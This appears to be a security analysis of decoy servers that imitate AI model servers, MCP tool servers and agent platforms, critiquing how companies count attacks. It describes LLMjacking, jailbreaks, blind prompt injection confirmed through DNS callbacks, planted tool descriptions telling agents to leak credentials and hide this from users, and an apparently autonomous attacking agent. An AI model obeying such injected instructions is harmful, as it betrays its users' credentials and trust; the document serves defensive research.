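The simplest way to profit from someone else's model server is to use it instead of paying for model access. Zenity recorded one group running five agents through a decoy after using up its paid credits. Error messages in the traffic showed that the group was using the decoy as a backup for its regular provider.

Others resell the access. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes "transfer stations" that sell access to leading models far below the retail price. The seller's software forwards each customer's prompt to the real provider using a key from a pool, and charges the customer. Sellers would lose money if they bought access at full price, so many use stolen keys. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard of the security company Vectoral, notes that they also exploit free trials, unprotected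 customer-support bots and stolen credit cards. In some of Unit 42's cases, thieves added a stolen credential to a transfer station within minutes and ran up nearly a million dollars in charges before anyone stopped them.

Open servers can supply the same market. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a supply chain that Pillar Security, another security company, observed through its decoys. Scanners find an open server. Two to eight hours later, on average, machines tied to a reseller called silver.inc try placeholder keys, list the models and check the quality of the answers. The reseller advertises access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40–60%. The delay suggests that the reseller watches public scan results, though it may run its own scans.

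The person whose prompts reach an open server may therefore be a reseller's customer. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) studied the routers that pass agents' requests to model providers. Visitors to the study's weakly configured decoys used 2 billion billed tokens (the short pieces of text by which providers charge), so the decoys were evidently connected to working models. The traffic included 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 sessions, the agent was already running in a mode that lets it act without asking permission. Some of these users may have thought they were using a cheap but legitimate service.

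### OllamaDrama

In their OllamaDrama study, Elzer and colleagues built two versions of a decoy called Ollure, neither of which runs a language model. The low-interaction version imitates Ollama's functions with fixed responses. The medium-interaction version also keeps track of what each visitor has done, answers simple sums and repeats phrases on request. To make the decoys more convincing, the team timed a real Ollama server and added similar delays, including one of nearly a minute when a visitor asked for a model not yet in memory.

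The researchers ran one decoy of each version in a cloud data centre in Frankfurt and one of each at a university, for 84 days from 29 June 2026. They recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. About 79% of the interactions only requested information such as the server's version or its list of models. Another 19% sent text for a model to process, and 1.4% tried to download, create, upload or delete models.

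| Content of the prompt | Number | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 31,703 | 56.8% |
| Random strings, "ping" and similar | 7,186 | 12.9% |
| Requests to repeat a word or number | 5,687 | 10.2% |
| Questions about the model or system | 4,148 | 7.4% |
| Greetings | 2,988 | 5.4% |
| General knowledge and creative writing | 2,008 | 3.6% |
| Requests to reverse a string | 1,536 | 2.8% |
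| Requests for earlier messages | 138 | 0.2% |
| Harmful requests, such as drug recipes | 19 | 0.03% |
| Other | 406 | 0.7% |

*Prompts recorded by Ollure, with Elzer and colleagues' counts for single prompts and chats combined.*

Questions about the model or system and requests for earlier messages make up about 1.5% of all interactions. This is a generous estimate of the share that attacked the prompt or the model, because it includes plain questions such as "What model are you exactly?" Other messages in this group tried to extract passwords or hidden instructions, sometimes through role-play or by switching languages. About one in 15,000 interactions was a harmful request. Elzer and colleagues saw no indirect prompt injection, but Ollure doesn't read web pages or e-mail, so attackers had little opportunity to try it.

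Some visitors attacked the server software instead. In 55 download requests, the visitor gave a file path in place of a model name, sometimes the path to cloud credentials or private login keys. Others tried to install cryptocurrency miners, and visitors used 27 requests to plant a message asking for a Bitcoin donation.

The two versions of the decoy attracted about the same number of addresses, 1,799 for low interaction and 1,859 for medium, but the low-interaction decoys received 203,303 requests and the medium-interaction ones 87,584. A single address sent 63,690 requests to one of the low-interaction decoys. Scripts may keep retrying after an unexpected response, in which case a less convincing decoy can record more "attacks" than a more convincing one.

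### InferD

*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) used a single server to imitate 14 services, including Ollama, vLLM, LiteLLM and the interfaces of commercial model providers. The server sent prewritten replies and never ran anything a visitor sent. In eight weeks between May and July 2026, it received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. Of these requests, 64% were for the list of models or the server's front page. Most addresses (71%) sent only one request.

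The paper doesn't give a share for attacks on the prompt or model. Its main finding is an attack on LiteLLM, which has a function for testing whether a tool server works. On a vulnerable installation, a visitor can use this function to run any program on the machine. Three addresses sent 601 requests containing a program that would search the machine for keys to cloud and AI services and return them inside what looked like a tool description. A defender who monitors only for suspicious outgoing connections would miss this, because the stolen keys leave in the reply to the attacker's request.

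The program came in two versions, and the second, which appeared three days after the first, could search more cloud systems. All three addresses used the same unusual name for their client software, which suggests a shared tool but not necessarily a single operator. This activity could count as 601 attacks, three attackers or perhaps one campaign. Hammouchi and Lenzini describe their deployment as a test of the software and make no claims about attackers in general.

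They also warn that a setup error can ruin a count of visitors' addresses. When a decoy runs in a software container, the usual network settings can replace every visitor's address with the container's gateway address. With this error, the log would still have looked complete, but all 2,342 addresses would have appeared as one.

A visitor can detect either decoy by asking it a question that needs a real model. Hammouchi and Lenzini expect only a small minority of traffic to include such questions. Such questions seem common among visitors who send prompts, since arithmetic and string reversal made up about 60% of the prompts Ollure recorded. Ollure's medium-interaction version can answer simple sums, but InferD can't work out any answers. A visitor who gets a wrong answer has little reason to send the prompt they came to run. Both studies therefore probably reveal more about how visitors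 test a server than about what they would do with a working one.

### Industry networks

Three companies that sell security products, Pillar Security, Zenity and Vectoral, run larger or more varied decoys. Vectoral uses its decoys to collect data for its fraud-detection models, and Zenity turns its findings into detection rules for its platform. All three benefit if the threat looks large, and none of their reports explains its counting rules as fully as the academic papers do.

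Cohen and Fogel report that Pillar recorded 35,000 "attack sessions" in 40 days around the turn of 2026. They don't define a session, and their average of 972 a day doesn't match the total, since 35,000 over 40 days is 875 a day. The total also includes sessions from outside the silver.inc operation. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for MCP servers.

Zenity counts nearly 10,000 attack attempts. That figure must leave out most reconnaissance, because Zenity Labs separately counts about 60,000 requests that checked whether its decoys were working and about 31,000 that read their lists of models, all between February and June 2026. Including those requests would have made the total about ten times as high. Two addresses sent about 44,000 requests that contained only "Hi" or "hello", and these requests probably make up most of the 60,000.

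In late October 2026, the company Vectoral launched 14 decoys that imitated LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama servers. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks, the largest request count. Only about 6% of the addresses ever asked a model to generate text. Lenhard calls jailbreaks rare and the overall lesson nothing groundbreaking, so there is less reason to suspect him of exaggerating.

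Dividing by sensor-days makes the request totals easier to compare. Vectoral's decoys received about 1,090 requests per sensor-day, Ollure's 866 and InferD's 432. These rates still mix very different visitors. The address that sent 63,690 requests to one Ollure decoy accounts for 190 of Ollure's 866 requests per sensor-day.

Adding the companies' totals would count some operators twice. GreyNoise, which also sells its threat data, recorded 91,403 sessions on its Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Two addresses produced 80,469 of these, or 88%, in eleven days. Cohen and Fogel link one of the two to silver.inc. The Pillar and GreyNoise reports therefore partly describe the same activity, so GreyNoise's report is not fully independent evidence of how widespread such attacks are.

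### Requests, addresses, sessions and operators

Vectoral's figures show how much the choice of unit matters.

| Type of request | Share of requests | Addresses | Share of addresses | Requests per address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing models, checking versions and status | 76.5% | 9,853 | 87% | 33 |
| Looking for passwords, keys and configuration files | 7.5% | 1,362 | 12% | 24 |
| Attacks on other software | 6.4% | 1,427 | 13% | 19 |
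| Using the model without permission | 5.8% | 630 | 6% | 39 |
| Jailbreaks and attempts to extract instructions | 1.8% | 32 | 0.3% | 240 |
| Looking for MCP and other tool servers | 1.4% | 2,161 | 19% | 3 |
| Tampering with models and settings | 0.7% | 342 | 3% | 9 |

*The last two columns are calculated from Lenhard's figures. The shares of addresses add up to more than 100% because one address can make several types of request.*

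Jailbreaks and attempts to extract instructions accounted for more requests than searches for tool servers did, but the searches came from 68 times as many addresses. Lenhard describes the 2,161 as a number of requests in the text, but 1.4% of all requests would be about 6,000, so the table's label is more likely to be right.

A single visitor can also substantially change a category's share of requests. One client asked the decoys 6,408 times to multiply 17 by 19. If those requests fall under unauthorised use of the model, they make up about a quarter of that category. Removing them would reduce the category's share of requests from 5.8% to 4.4%, but its number of addresses by only one.

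Counting sessions should reduce the effect of such repetition, but only if each session groups several requests. Under the common rule that a session ends after 30 minutes of silence, one address can start at most 48 sessions a day on one decoy, so two addresses could start at most 1,056 in eleven days. GreyNoise would have needed at least 77 decoys, all visited day and night, to reach 80,469. A GreyNoise session is more likely to be close to a single request. The counts in the company's list of the most common prompts support this, since they total about 88,600, only slightly more than one per session.

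Elzer and colleagues use a 30-minute rule, but they count visits from one address as separate sessions if the name of the client software differs. That name is easy to fake, and a script that changes it with every request would start a new session each time.

The number of operators would be the most useful figure for estimating how many people attack AI systems, but it is the hardest to obtain. Vectoral's 32 addresses may belong to far fewer than 32 people. Lenhard describes two of the jailbreak efforts as related but does not group all the addresses into campaigns.

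Lists of known malicious addresses can catch reconnaissance but miss visitors who connect agents to the decoys. Zenity Labs found that several sources had already flagged nine of its ten busiest reconnaissance addresses as suspicious or malicious. It also examined three visitors who had connected agents, two with hacking tools and one with instructions for reverse-engineering websites, and found that none of their addresses had been flagged.

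### Why a jailbreak on a free model server is usually not an attack on an agent

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is meant to override instructions that someone else has given the model. Both can use the same words, such as "ignore all previous instructions", but a visitor to an open model server usually has nobody else's instructions to override.

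The server typically keeps no memory between requests, so the client sends the whole conversation, the list of available tools and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) with each request. With the woman's e-mail assistant, her software supplies all of this and an attacker slips hostile text into it. On an open model server, the visitor supplies everything himself. If his jailbreak works, he gets a free model that refuses less, but he doesn't gain access to anyone's inbox or files.

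Zenity Labs recorded a visitor who sent an Ollama decoy the definitions of 150 hacking tools. The model would have chosen which tool to use, and the visitor's own software would have run it. Another visitor connected Codex to a LiteLLM decoy and replaced its system prompt with one that claimed full legal authorisation and banned ethical warnings. This visitor was configuring his own agent, but a search for suspicious phrases could mislabel the new prompt as prompt injection. Such agents can still harm others, and one visitor aimed his agent at a live website.

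Some visitors try to extract secrets they made up themselves. One of Vectoral's visitors told the model that it was a payment assistant, gave it a fake key, and then asked it to repeat its instructions word for word. The visitor was probably testing whether the model would reveal a secret, although in the log this looks like an attempt to steal a company's key.

Visitors who want a model that doesn't refuse can download an "abliterated" one, which has been altered to remove its tendency to refuse. This is easier than jailbreaking a model. Ollure recorded 501 requests to download abliterated models, compared with 19 harmful prompts. The number of jailbreaks is therefore also a poor measure of how many visitors want an unrestricted model.

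There are exceptions. A real server's model may contain the owner's instructions, and a visitor who extracts them is attacking the owner. One of Vectoral's visitors asked the model to list any internal machine names and keys, which on a real server would also be the owner's secrets.

Visitors can also attack agents that other people have connected to the server. Ollure received 29 attempts to create a model with an official model's name, and some of Vectoral's visitors tried to replace the model in use. Anyone who controls that model can change the tool calls it sends to other people's agents. One request to Ollure tried to create a model that would add to every prompt an instruction to send user data to an outside address. This comes much closer to prompt injection against someone's agent, but the sender was probably testing for a weakness, because the address was a placeholder that could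 not have received data.

### Following a stolen credential

A decoy's log usually ends when the visitor leaves, but a canary credential can show what a thief does next. The blogger hrbrmstr, who runs a small network of decoys with Glenn Thorpe, put fake credentials for Amazon's cloud in configuration files that visitors could download. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, hrbrmstr (2026) reports that visitors from six Google Cloud machines stole 53 sets of them in six days, although the body of the post gives the number as 52.

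On 29 August 2026, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of credentials. Within ten seconds it began trying to use them on Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs language models for paying customers. It made 19 calls to one of Amazon's cheapest models. The credentials carried a rule that denied every action, so Amazon refused all the calls, and the attempts triggered alerts. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels also took a credential and tried the same model ten seconds later. That machine does not appear in the decoys' own logs, so the canary provided the only record of the theft.

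The later calls are better evidence of motive than the downloads. Someone who collects configuration files could have many motives, but this thief immediately checked whether the credentials gave access to a language model. hrbrmstr suggests three possible reasons: to test the credentials before selling them, to use the model for free, or to find out what else the credentials would unlock. The choice of a very cheap model is consistent with all three.

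The case also shows how easily one operation can look like many visitors. During each run, the script identified itself as 43 to 473 different programs, including the web crawlers of well-known AI companies. Under Ollure's session rule, one run could appear as hundreds of sessions. But hrbrmstr can't tell whether the six machines belonged to one person or to several people sharing a tool.

Canaries can also link addresses that would otherwise look unrelated. In another campaign at the same decoys, one set of machines stole the credentials and a different set tried to use them on Amazon's e-mail and text-message services. The stolen credentials link the two sets, which a count of addresses would record as separate visitors.

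Canaries detect thieves only if the thieves find them and try to use them. Nobody used InferD's planted credentials in eight weeks, which Hammouchi and Lenzini attribute to the credentials not yet being in circulation. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, and others used it to generate 100 million tokens. The researchers had posted the key on Chinese forums and in chat groups where people share access to models, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. They also sent canary credentials for Amazon's cloud through 400 free routers, and 17 of the routers, about 4%, later tried them. More may have kept a copy, because saving the credentials without trying them would not have set off an alert.

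## Decoy tool servers from 2025 to 2026

An MCP server gives tools to AI agents, but a stranger can also use those tools through an ordinary program with no language model. The program sends a handshake with the protocol version it supports, requests the list of tools, and calls any tool on it. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* points out that the protocol doesn't require authentication, so someone who finds an open server with a shell tool can run commands without breaking in.

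Search engines and researchers also send handshakes and request lists of tools, so a tool call is a better sign of an attack.

### No MCP attacks in 2025

By early November 2025, GreyNoise had run decoy MCP servers in three configurations. One was open to everyone, one required an API key, and one imitated a developer's server with an exposed key, to see whether anyone would use the key. Scanners found every decoy within days. After that, GreyNoise recorded only the ordinary web and SSH probes that reach any internet-facing machine, and no attacks specific to MCP.

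The company sells threat data and had little commercial reason to report finding nothing, which makes the result more credible. But its summary doesn't give the number of decoys or how long they ran, and both affect how much a null result shows. When decoys record no attacks, the highest average rate compatible with the data at 95% confidence is about three divided by the number of sensor-days (the number of decoys multiplied by the days they ran). Three decoys running for a week would rule out only rates above one attack per decoy per week. A hundred decoys running for 90 days would rule out rates above one attack per 3,000 sensor-days, or about one every eight years for each decoy. Without those numbers, a reader can conclude only that attacks weren't common enough for a handful of decoys to reliably record one within about a week.

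The result also covers only attackers who had some way of finding the decoys. According to mbgsec's short commentary *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025), it would have been useful for GreyNoise to include a server whose code is public on GitHub. mbgsec also thought it strange that no security companies were scanning for MCP servers. GreyNoise may have seen such scans but treated their handshakes as background noise, because its wider network was already recording more and more scanners that looked for MCP servers.

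Attacks had begun by January 2026. OffSeq's *GreyNoise Labs Weekly OAST Report* (2026), a repost of a GreyNoise bulletin, describes a campaign in the week ending 9 January that tried command injection on MCP servers, hiding shell commands in inputs so that the servers would run them. Later that month, most of the traffic at Pillar Security's decoys came from a campaign that only looked for MCP servers, which the company regards as preparation for moving deeper into victims' networks.

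### One decoy from May to July 2026

The most detailed count of what visitors do with an MCP server's tools comes from a decoy that researchers left open without a password between May and July 2026. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* reposts a summary from AlienVault OTX, a service for sharing threat data, and doesn't name the researchers. About 1,000 sources reached the decoy, 596 of them communicated with it over MCP, and 24 went on to exploit it.

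The 24 visitors ran 628 shell commands, read 255 files and looked up 248 entries in a store of secrets, an average of about 47 tool calls each. Nineteen looked for credentials, and four tried to break out of the container, the isolated environment in which the server ran. Someone later used three of the stolen credentials on a live AWS account, in two cases to run language models on Bedrock, so at least some of the visitors were interested in LLMjacking. The summary doesn't mention prompt injection. The visitors gave commands directly to the tools, so there was no model to inject prompts into.

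Most of the 596 may only have been scanning for MCP servers. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) examined 14 days of logs from a small web host that ran no MCP server. The host received valid MCP handshakes from 49 addresses. If 49 new addresses appeared every two weeks, it would receive handshakes from about 320 in three months, even with no MCP server to attack.

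Some of the 596 were probably surveying MCP servers. Censys began scanning for them on 24 April 2026, just before the decoy's first month, with a probe that lists each server's tools but doesn't call them. Knostic, a security company, has also confirmed MCP servers by requesting their tool lists. A decoy would log both companies as speaking the protocol.

Some of the exploiters may have been researchers. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 real MCP servers in July 2026 with attack techniques such as SQL injection, which slips database commands into an input. A decoy tested the same way would have recorded activity very similar to an attack. Researchers are less likely to have escaped containers or later used stolen credentials, so most of the 24 were probably hostile.

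The summary also reports that activity rose from 39 tool calls in May to 877 by mid-July. If the 877 calls all came in the first half of July, the daily rate was about 46 times May's. If 877 is the total since the decoy started, the average daily rate after May was about 15 times May's. Both estimates assume that the decoy ran for all of May. If it started halfway through the month, both multiples would be half as large.

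Either way, just 18 more visitors making 47 calls each would account for the rise. The decoy was also getting older, and search engines may have listed it in June or July. Monthly counts of the sources exploiting several decoys of different ages would show whether more attackers were coming.

Its age also complicates a comparison with GreyNoise. Over the whole run, the decoy recorded 24 exploiters in at most 92 days, or about one every four days. At that rate, GreyNoise's three decoys would have recorded about 11 during their two weeks in 2025, and would have been very unlikely to record none. But GreyNoise's decoys were new too, and this one's 39 calls in May could have come from a single visitor. Attacks on MCP servers probably became more common between the two experiments. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, from Wiz, a cloud security company with its own decoys, also lists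 the exploitation of exposed MCP servers among its main findings.

### A visitor that took 94 actions

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs MadPot, a network of tens of thousands of decoys. On 3 December 2026, AWS published a review of attacks on the decoys that imitate AI software. *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target* (Sugue, 2026) describes a decoy MCP server with made-up tools for fetching cloud credentials and running commands.

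A visitor asked this decoy for its list of tools. Within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions, it picked the tool that returned credentials and used it correctly. It tested the credentials within ten seconds and soon opened a second connection over SSH. Over the next 12.7 minutes it took 94 actions without a syntax error. It set up scheduled jobs to keep its access, mapped storage and user accounts, and requested a key for Bedrock. It also tried five ways of moving fake data out of the decoy, switching when one failed.

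AWS concluded with moderate confidence that the visitor was an autonomous AI agent. It argued that a person would have needed longer to understand unfamiliar tools, and that a fixed script wouldn't normally be able to use them. The timing of the visitor's actions also suggested an agent. Antipov (2026) wrote in *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации*, a Russian news report, that about a quarter of the actions came less than half a second apart, while the longest pauses lasted 30 to 68 seconds and coincided with changes of tactic.

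The 348-millisecond response is good evidence that it did not come from a person, but it could have come from a script. Palisade's own GPT-4o agents were slower, taking 1.2 seconds on average to respond to its SSH decoy. A script that searched the tool list for the word "credentials" could easily have reacted within 348 milliseconds, and if the tool needed no inputs, the script would have had nothing else to work out. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AWS acknowledged a carefully written script could be as fast.

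The pauses are more persuasive. An agent can write several commands at once and run them quickly, then wait while its model decides how to respond to a failure. That would produce both the very short gaps and the long ones. But a script with five prepared methods and a long timeout could produce a similar pattern, so moderate confidence seems right.

MadPot's decoy model servers provide more direct evidence of AI attackers, because an agent that uses one has to send it prompts. According to CJ Moses of Amazon, MadPot captured requests between 3 October and 5 November 2026 from agents built with ARTEX, an open-source program for testing computer defences. The requests included the agents' working memory from criminal campaigns. Sugue describes another operator who ran a team of agents through an exposed model server. The operator gave them jobs such as guessing passwords and inventing cryptocurrency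 frauds, and set up a chat channel where they could share results.

These cases show that attackers use agents, but not how often. The 94-action visit is one session from a network that records nearly 2 billion interactions a day. Calculating a rate would require AWS to report how many visitors listed the same decoy's tools and how many of those behaved like agents.

### Hidden instructions in tool descriptions

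The other visitors to these MCP decoys mostly behaved like ordinary intruders, but in August 2026 one visitor to a MadPot decoy tried to prepare a prompt injection by writing fake tool definitions with hidden instructions. An agent's model reads a tool's description before deciding whether to call the tool, so the hidden instructions could reach any agent that connected to the server. According to Sugue, the instructions were for an agent to send credentials to an outside server, write a ransomware script or ignore its safety rules, and to hide them from its user.

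Decoys that wait for connections usually miss indirect prompt injection. A decoy tool server is an exception because the attacker has to connect to it to plant the instructions. It can therefore record the exact instructions and when they arrived.

It is unknown whether the fake tool definitions would have worked, because the server never registered them and AWS saw no agent read them. The visitor deleted files after finishing, and AWS thinks he was testing the method. The case is good evidence that someone outside a laboratory was developing this attack in 2026, but a single attempt is weak evidence of how common the attack is. Most decoys also could not record a similar attempt if their operators gave visitors no way to write files or change the tool list.

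### How to read a ninefold rise

According to Sugue, AWS counted about 680,000 attempts to attack AI software through known flaws between January and March 2026, and 6.2 million between July and September. The Taiwanese news report *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* (林, 2026) gives the first figure as about 689,000. AWS describes the change as an 800% increase, or nine times the earlier count. Attempts on all the other technologies that MadPot imitates rose by about 80%. The AI figures combine attacks on software flaws in model servers, gateways and MCP servers, so they do not measure prompt injection.

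A total like this is the product of four quantities:

attempts counted = AI decoys × campaigns per decoy × attempts per campaign on each decoy × share of attempts recognised.

Suppose AWS doubled the number of AI decoys and improved its detection rules to recognise 50% more attempts from the same traffic. If each campaign also sent twice as many attempts, and the number of campaigns per decoy rose by 50%, the total number of recorded attempts would be 2 × 1.5 × 2 × 1.5 = 9 times as large, although the owner of a real server would face only 50% more campaigns.

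Dividing 9 by the 1.8 for other technologies gives 5, which removes any growth that affected the whole network equally, such as a general increase in the number of decoys. It doesn't remove growth specific to AI decoys, which AWS had an obvious reason to add faster than decoys for older technology. Press reports of the findings don't give the number of AI decoys MadPot had in either quarter.

According to SecurityWeek's *AWS Using MadPot Decoy System to Disrupt APTs, Botnets*, the network as a whole once recorded just over 100 million interactions a day, of which about 500,000 were malicious. The daily total has since risen twentyfold to nearly 2 billion, and attackers alone are unlikely to account for the increase.

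Detection rules could matter just as much, because AWS can count an attempt on a known flaw only if it can recognise it. More than 70% of the AI exploits that MadPot recorded in 2026 had not appeared in its data before, and nearly half targeted flaws that became public that year. The third quarter's total could rise because attackers started using newly disclosed flaws, or because AWS wrote a rule in June for attacks that had been arriving since January. AWS could distinguish the two by applying its current rules to stored traffic from the first quarter.

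One busy operator could also produce the entire increase of about 5.5 million. As a hypothetical example, if MadPot had 10,000 AI decoys, a script that tried six exploits a day on each would make 5.52 million attempts in the 92 days of the third quarter. On GreyNoise's Ollama decoys, two addresses did produce 88% of the sessions. Counting campaigns, or even source addresses, would show much better whether more people are attacking AI software. Given what other decoys recorded in 2026, some of the growth is probably real, but nobody outside AWS can tell whether the real growth is closer to 50% or 800%.

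### The wait for a first attack

AWS also reports that the median time before an AI-specific exploit reached a new AI decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. Adding more decoys of the same kind can raise a total but doesn't by itself change this median. The drop is therefore better evidence of more frequent attempts on each decoy than the ninefold rise is, although it covers a longer period.

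It isn't evidence that individual attackers work faster. If attempts arrive at random at an average rate λ, the median wait for the first one is

t = ln 2 / λ.

An 11-fold fall in the wait then means that recognised attempts arrive 11 times as often. New detection rules would also shorten the wait, because AWS would recognise earlier attempts that it used to miss. Switching to decoys that imitate more popular software would shorten it too.

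The change could again come from very few operators. For example, a single scanner might try every address in turn and start again when it finishes. If each round takes 39 hours, half of new decoys wait less than 19.5 hours for their first attempt. If the operator rents more machines and cuts each round to about three and a half hours, the median wait falls to 107 minutes.

The fastest exploit arrived 87 seconds after a decoy went live. Under the same formula, with a median of 107 minutes, about one new decoy in a hundred would receive an exploit that quickly by chance, so some such cases are likely in a network as large as MadPot. AI-specific exploits still usually take longer to arrive than exploits against ordinary decoys. An earlier AWS post reports that scanners find a new MadPot sensor in about 90 seconds, and that someone tries to exploit it within three minutes on average.

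### How many real servers are exposed

To estimate attacks on real systems from attacks on decoys, researchers need to know how many comparable systems are exposed. Censys found 12,520 MCP services on 8,758 addresses by 28 April 2026, and more than 21,000 by 6 May. It had started scanning only on 24 April and was still finding existing servers, so the actual number is unlikely to have grown by two-thirds in those eight days. Because the scans began after the first quarter ended, they can't show whether the ninefold rise at MadPot outpaced the growth in exposed MCP servers.

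Padilla drew candidates from 11 sources, including Censys, and checked up to 4,110 web addresses in each round, but he was looking for servers in actual use and confirmed only 640 in July 2026. An estimate of total attacks could therefore differ by a factor of more than 30 depending on which survey a researcher uses. Decoys inflate the larger figure slightly. Censys found one server name, "prod-corp-mcp-server", on 18 hosts that offered what looked like a company's database settings and API keys, and judged it most likely a honeypot.

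Most exposed MCP servers are also poor matches for the decoys. Many offer news, recipes or market data, which are less useful to an intruder than a shell. Censys classed 687 services as giving control of the underlying system, and about 90 had tools with names such as "run_command". The decoy of May to July 2026 was more like these. If each of the 687 had met 24 exploiters, as that decoy did, they would have received about 16,500 hostile visits in total over the same period. The number of attackers would still be unknown, because the same 24 could have visited every server.

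The estimate of 16,500 may well be too high, because many servers are online only briefly. When Padilla repeated his search about three days later, 41.6% of the 464 servers he had confirmed in the previous round were gone. At that rate, half of any group would disappear within four days. Some of the missing servers may only have moved or gone offline temporarily, but few would resemble a decoy that stays up for months. At the May rate of 39 tool calls a month, a server that lasted four days would receive about five on average, and since attackers make their calls in bursts, most such servers would probably receive none.

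## Evidence of prompt injection at decoy agent platforms

A decoy model server or tool server gives attackers little opportunity for prompt injection, because visitors either write the model's instructions themselves or call the tools without a model. An agent platform, which is software for building and running agents, gives them more because it connects a model to its owner's instructions, stored credentials and tools that can act. Two security companies, Wiz and Sekoia, reported on decoy agent platforms in the second half of 2026. Wiz attributes some of the break-ins at its decoys to prompt injection but has none of the prompts. Sekoia saw what an intruder gave its agent, but he seems to have wanted help hacking other people.

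### How blind prompt injection works

In August 2026, Wiz published findings from 90 days of attacks on its decoys. It reports that attackers sent prompts to decoys of LangChain, Flowise, OpenWebUI and Node-RED, trying to make an agent run a command on its own machine. LangChain and Flowise are tools for building agents, OpenWebUI is a chat interface for language models, and Node-RED automates tasks by linking components into workflows.

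An attacker who sends such a prompt may never see the result, for example because the agent replies with only a short final answer. The attacker can instead tell the agent to do something they can observe from elsewhere. Wiz calls this blind prompt injection, after an older technique against websites.

Attackers usually check whether an injected prompt worked by watching for a DNS lookup. The attacker controls a domain or uses a subdomain from a testing service that logs lookups. He makes up a hostname under it that includes a random string, and writes a prompt telling the agent to contact that hostname using its shell tool. If the agent complies, its machine must first look up the hostname's address. The query passes through ordinary DNS servers to the one responsible for the domain, which logs the hostname. From the log, the attacker can tell that the command ran and use the random string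 to identify the target.

The name also contains an IP address. Wiz describes it as the attacker's, but the address in its example is the victim's. The victim's address would be more useful to someone testing thousands of machines, because the query usually reaches them from a DNS server rather than directly from the victim.

After a successful lookup, the attackers had the machine fetch more commands from Pastebin, a public text-sharing site. The successful sessions ended with a program that mines cryptocurrency.

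### Did a prompt cause the commands?

Wiz acknowledges that it doesn't have the prompts. It reconstructed the example in its report from published injection techniques and the process tree, a record of which programs started which others. A process tree can show that an agent platform opened a shell and that the shell made the lookup, but not why the platform opened the shell. Wiz recommends watching for AI software that starts a shell because this catches attackers however they got in, which also means that it can't identify the method they used.

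Attackers could run commands on these platforms without persuading a model. According to CSO Online's *Hackers exploit a critical Flowise flaw affecting thousands of AI workflows* (2026), attackers were already using a flaw in Flowise to insert their own JavaScript code in April 2026, when close to 15,000 Flowise servers were exposed to the internet. The flaw was in a component that connects agents to MCP servers, but no model had to read the attackers' code. Anyone who can edit workflows on an unprotected Node-RED server can also run system commands, because Node-RED has a standard component that runs them.

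The same is true of Langflow, a similar platform that Wiz also ran as a decoy. Sysdig, a cloud security company, describes a flaw that lets a stranger run Python code through a Langflow function meant for checking code. The security company TrendAI captured 1,180 attempts to exploit that function at its own Langflow decoys between May 2025 and July 2026, about 80 a month.

An attacker can trigger a callback without a shell. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* describes attackers who abused model downloads and webhooks (addresses that a program notifies when something happens) to try to make GreyNoise's decoys contact a machine the attackers controlled. An operator who counted every callback as a prompt injection would wrongly include these.

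Wiz's evidence of a single method across four programs slightly favours prompt injection, because attackers could try one prompt on any agent with a shell tool, whereas a software exploit usually works on only one program. But attack tools often include exploits for many programs. A mining server that Wiz lists appeared in the attacks on both LangChain and Node-RED, so one operator or tool may account for much of the activity.

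Another detail, however, suggests a tool built for ordinary command execution. The one encoded command that Wiz publishes changes a file's permissions and prints a random word before and after. Such markers help a program find a command's output within a longer reply, so they are useless to an attacker who can't see any output. But the attacker may have been able to see output by that stage, or may have reused an older script unchanged.

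Wiz has good evidence that attackers ran commands on its decoys. Prompt injection is a plausible explanation for some of those commands, but Wiz hasn't ruled out ordinary exploits. It also doesn't say which decoys had a working model or a shell tool. Because it doesn't report how many decoys, sources or attempts there were, readers couldn't calculate a rate even if every case was a real injection.

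Two more logs would probably settle the matter.

| Log | If a prompt caused the command | If an ordinary exploit caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming requests | Text sent to a chat function | Code or settings sent to a function that runs them |
| Calls to the model | The attacker's text goes in and a tool call comes out | No related call |
| Process tree | The platform starts a shell | The platform starts a shell |
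| DNS lookups | The attacker's name | The attacker's name |

*Traces that each explanation would typically leave on a decoy agent platform.*

Wiz's evidence comes from the process tree and the DNS lookups, which would look the same under both explanations. Its decoys could record prompts in at least some cases, because Wiz quotes a visitor's prompt asking a LiteLLM decoy for the model's name. Even without the prompts, if a decoy used a commercial model, the provider would have usage records. If those records include no call shortly before the shell opened, a prompt is unlikely to have opened the shell.

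The attacker's random string would also help the operator trace the attack. If it appears in a chat message, then the model's tool call, then the DNS lookup, the three records almost certainly belong to the same attack. If it first appears in code that the visitor sent to a code-checking function, the attack was an ordinary exploit. Searching the logs for natural language would be less reliable, because attack code can contain it even when no agent on the victim's side needs to read it. Sysdig describes one such operation, known as JADEPUFFER, whose code contained written reasoning about targets and next steps, probably because a language model wrote it.

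Some attacks would involve both prompt injection and the exploitation of a software flaw. Suppose an agent answers questions about a spreadsheet by having its model write a short program, which the platform runs without checking. A visitor could inject a prompt by wording a question so that the program does something harmful.

### An intruder who wanted the agent's help

Sekoia published an account of an attack on its decoy Flowise server in October 2026. The intruder stole credentials from the server and tried to turn its agent into what Sekoia calls an "interactive offensive assistant" by giving it real-world reconnaissance material about possible targets.

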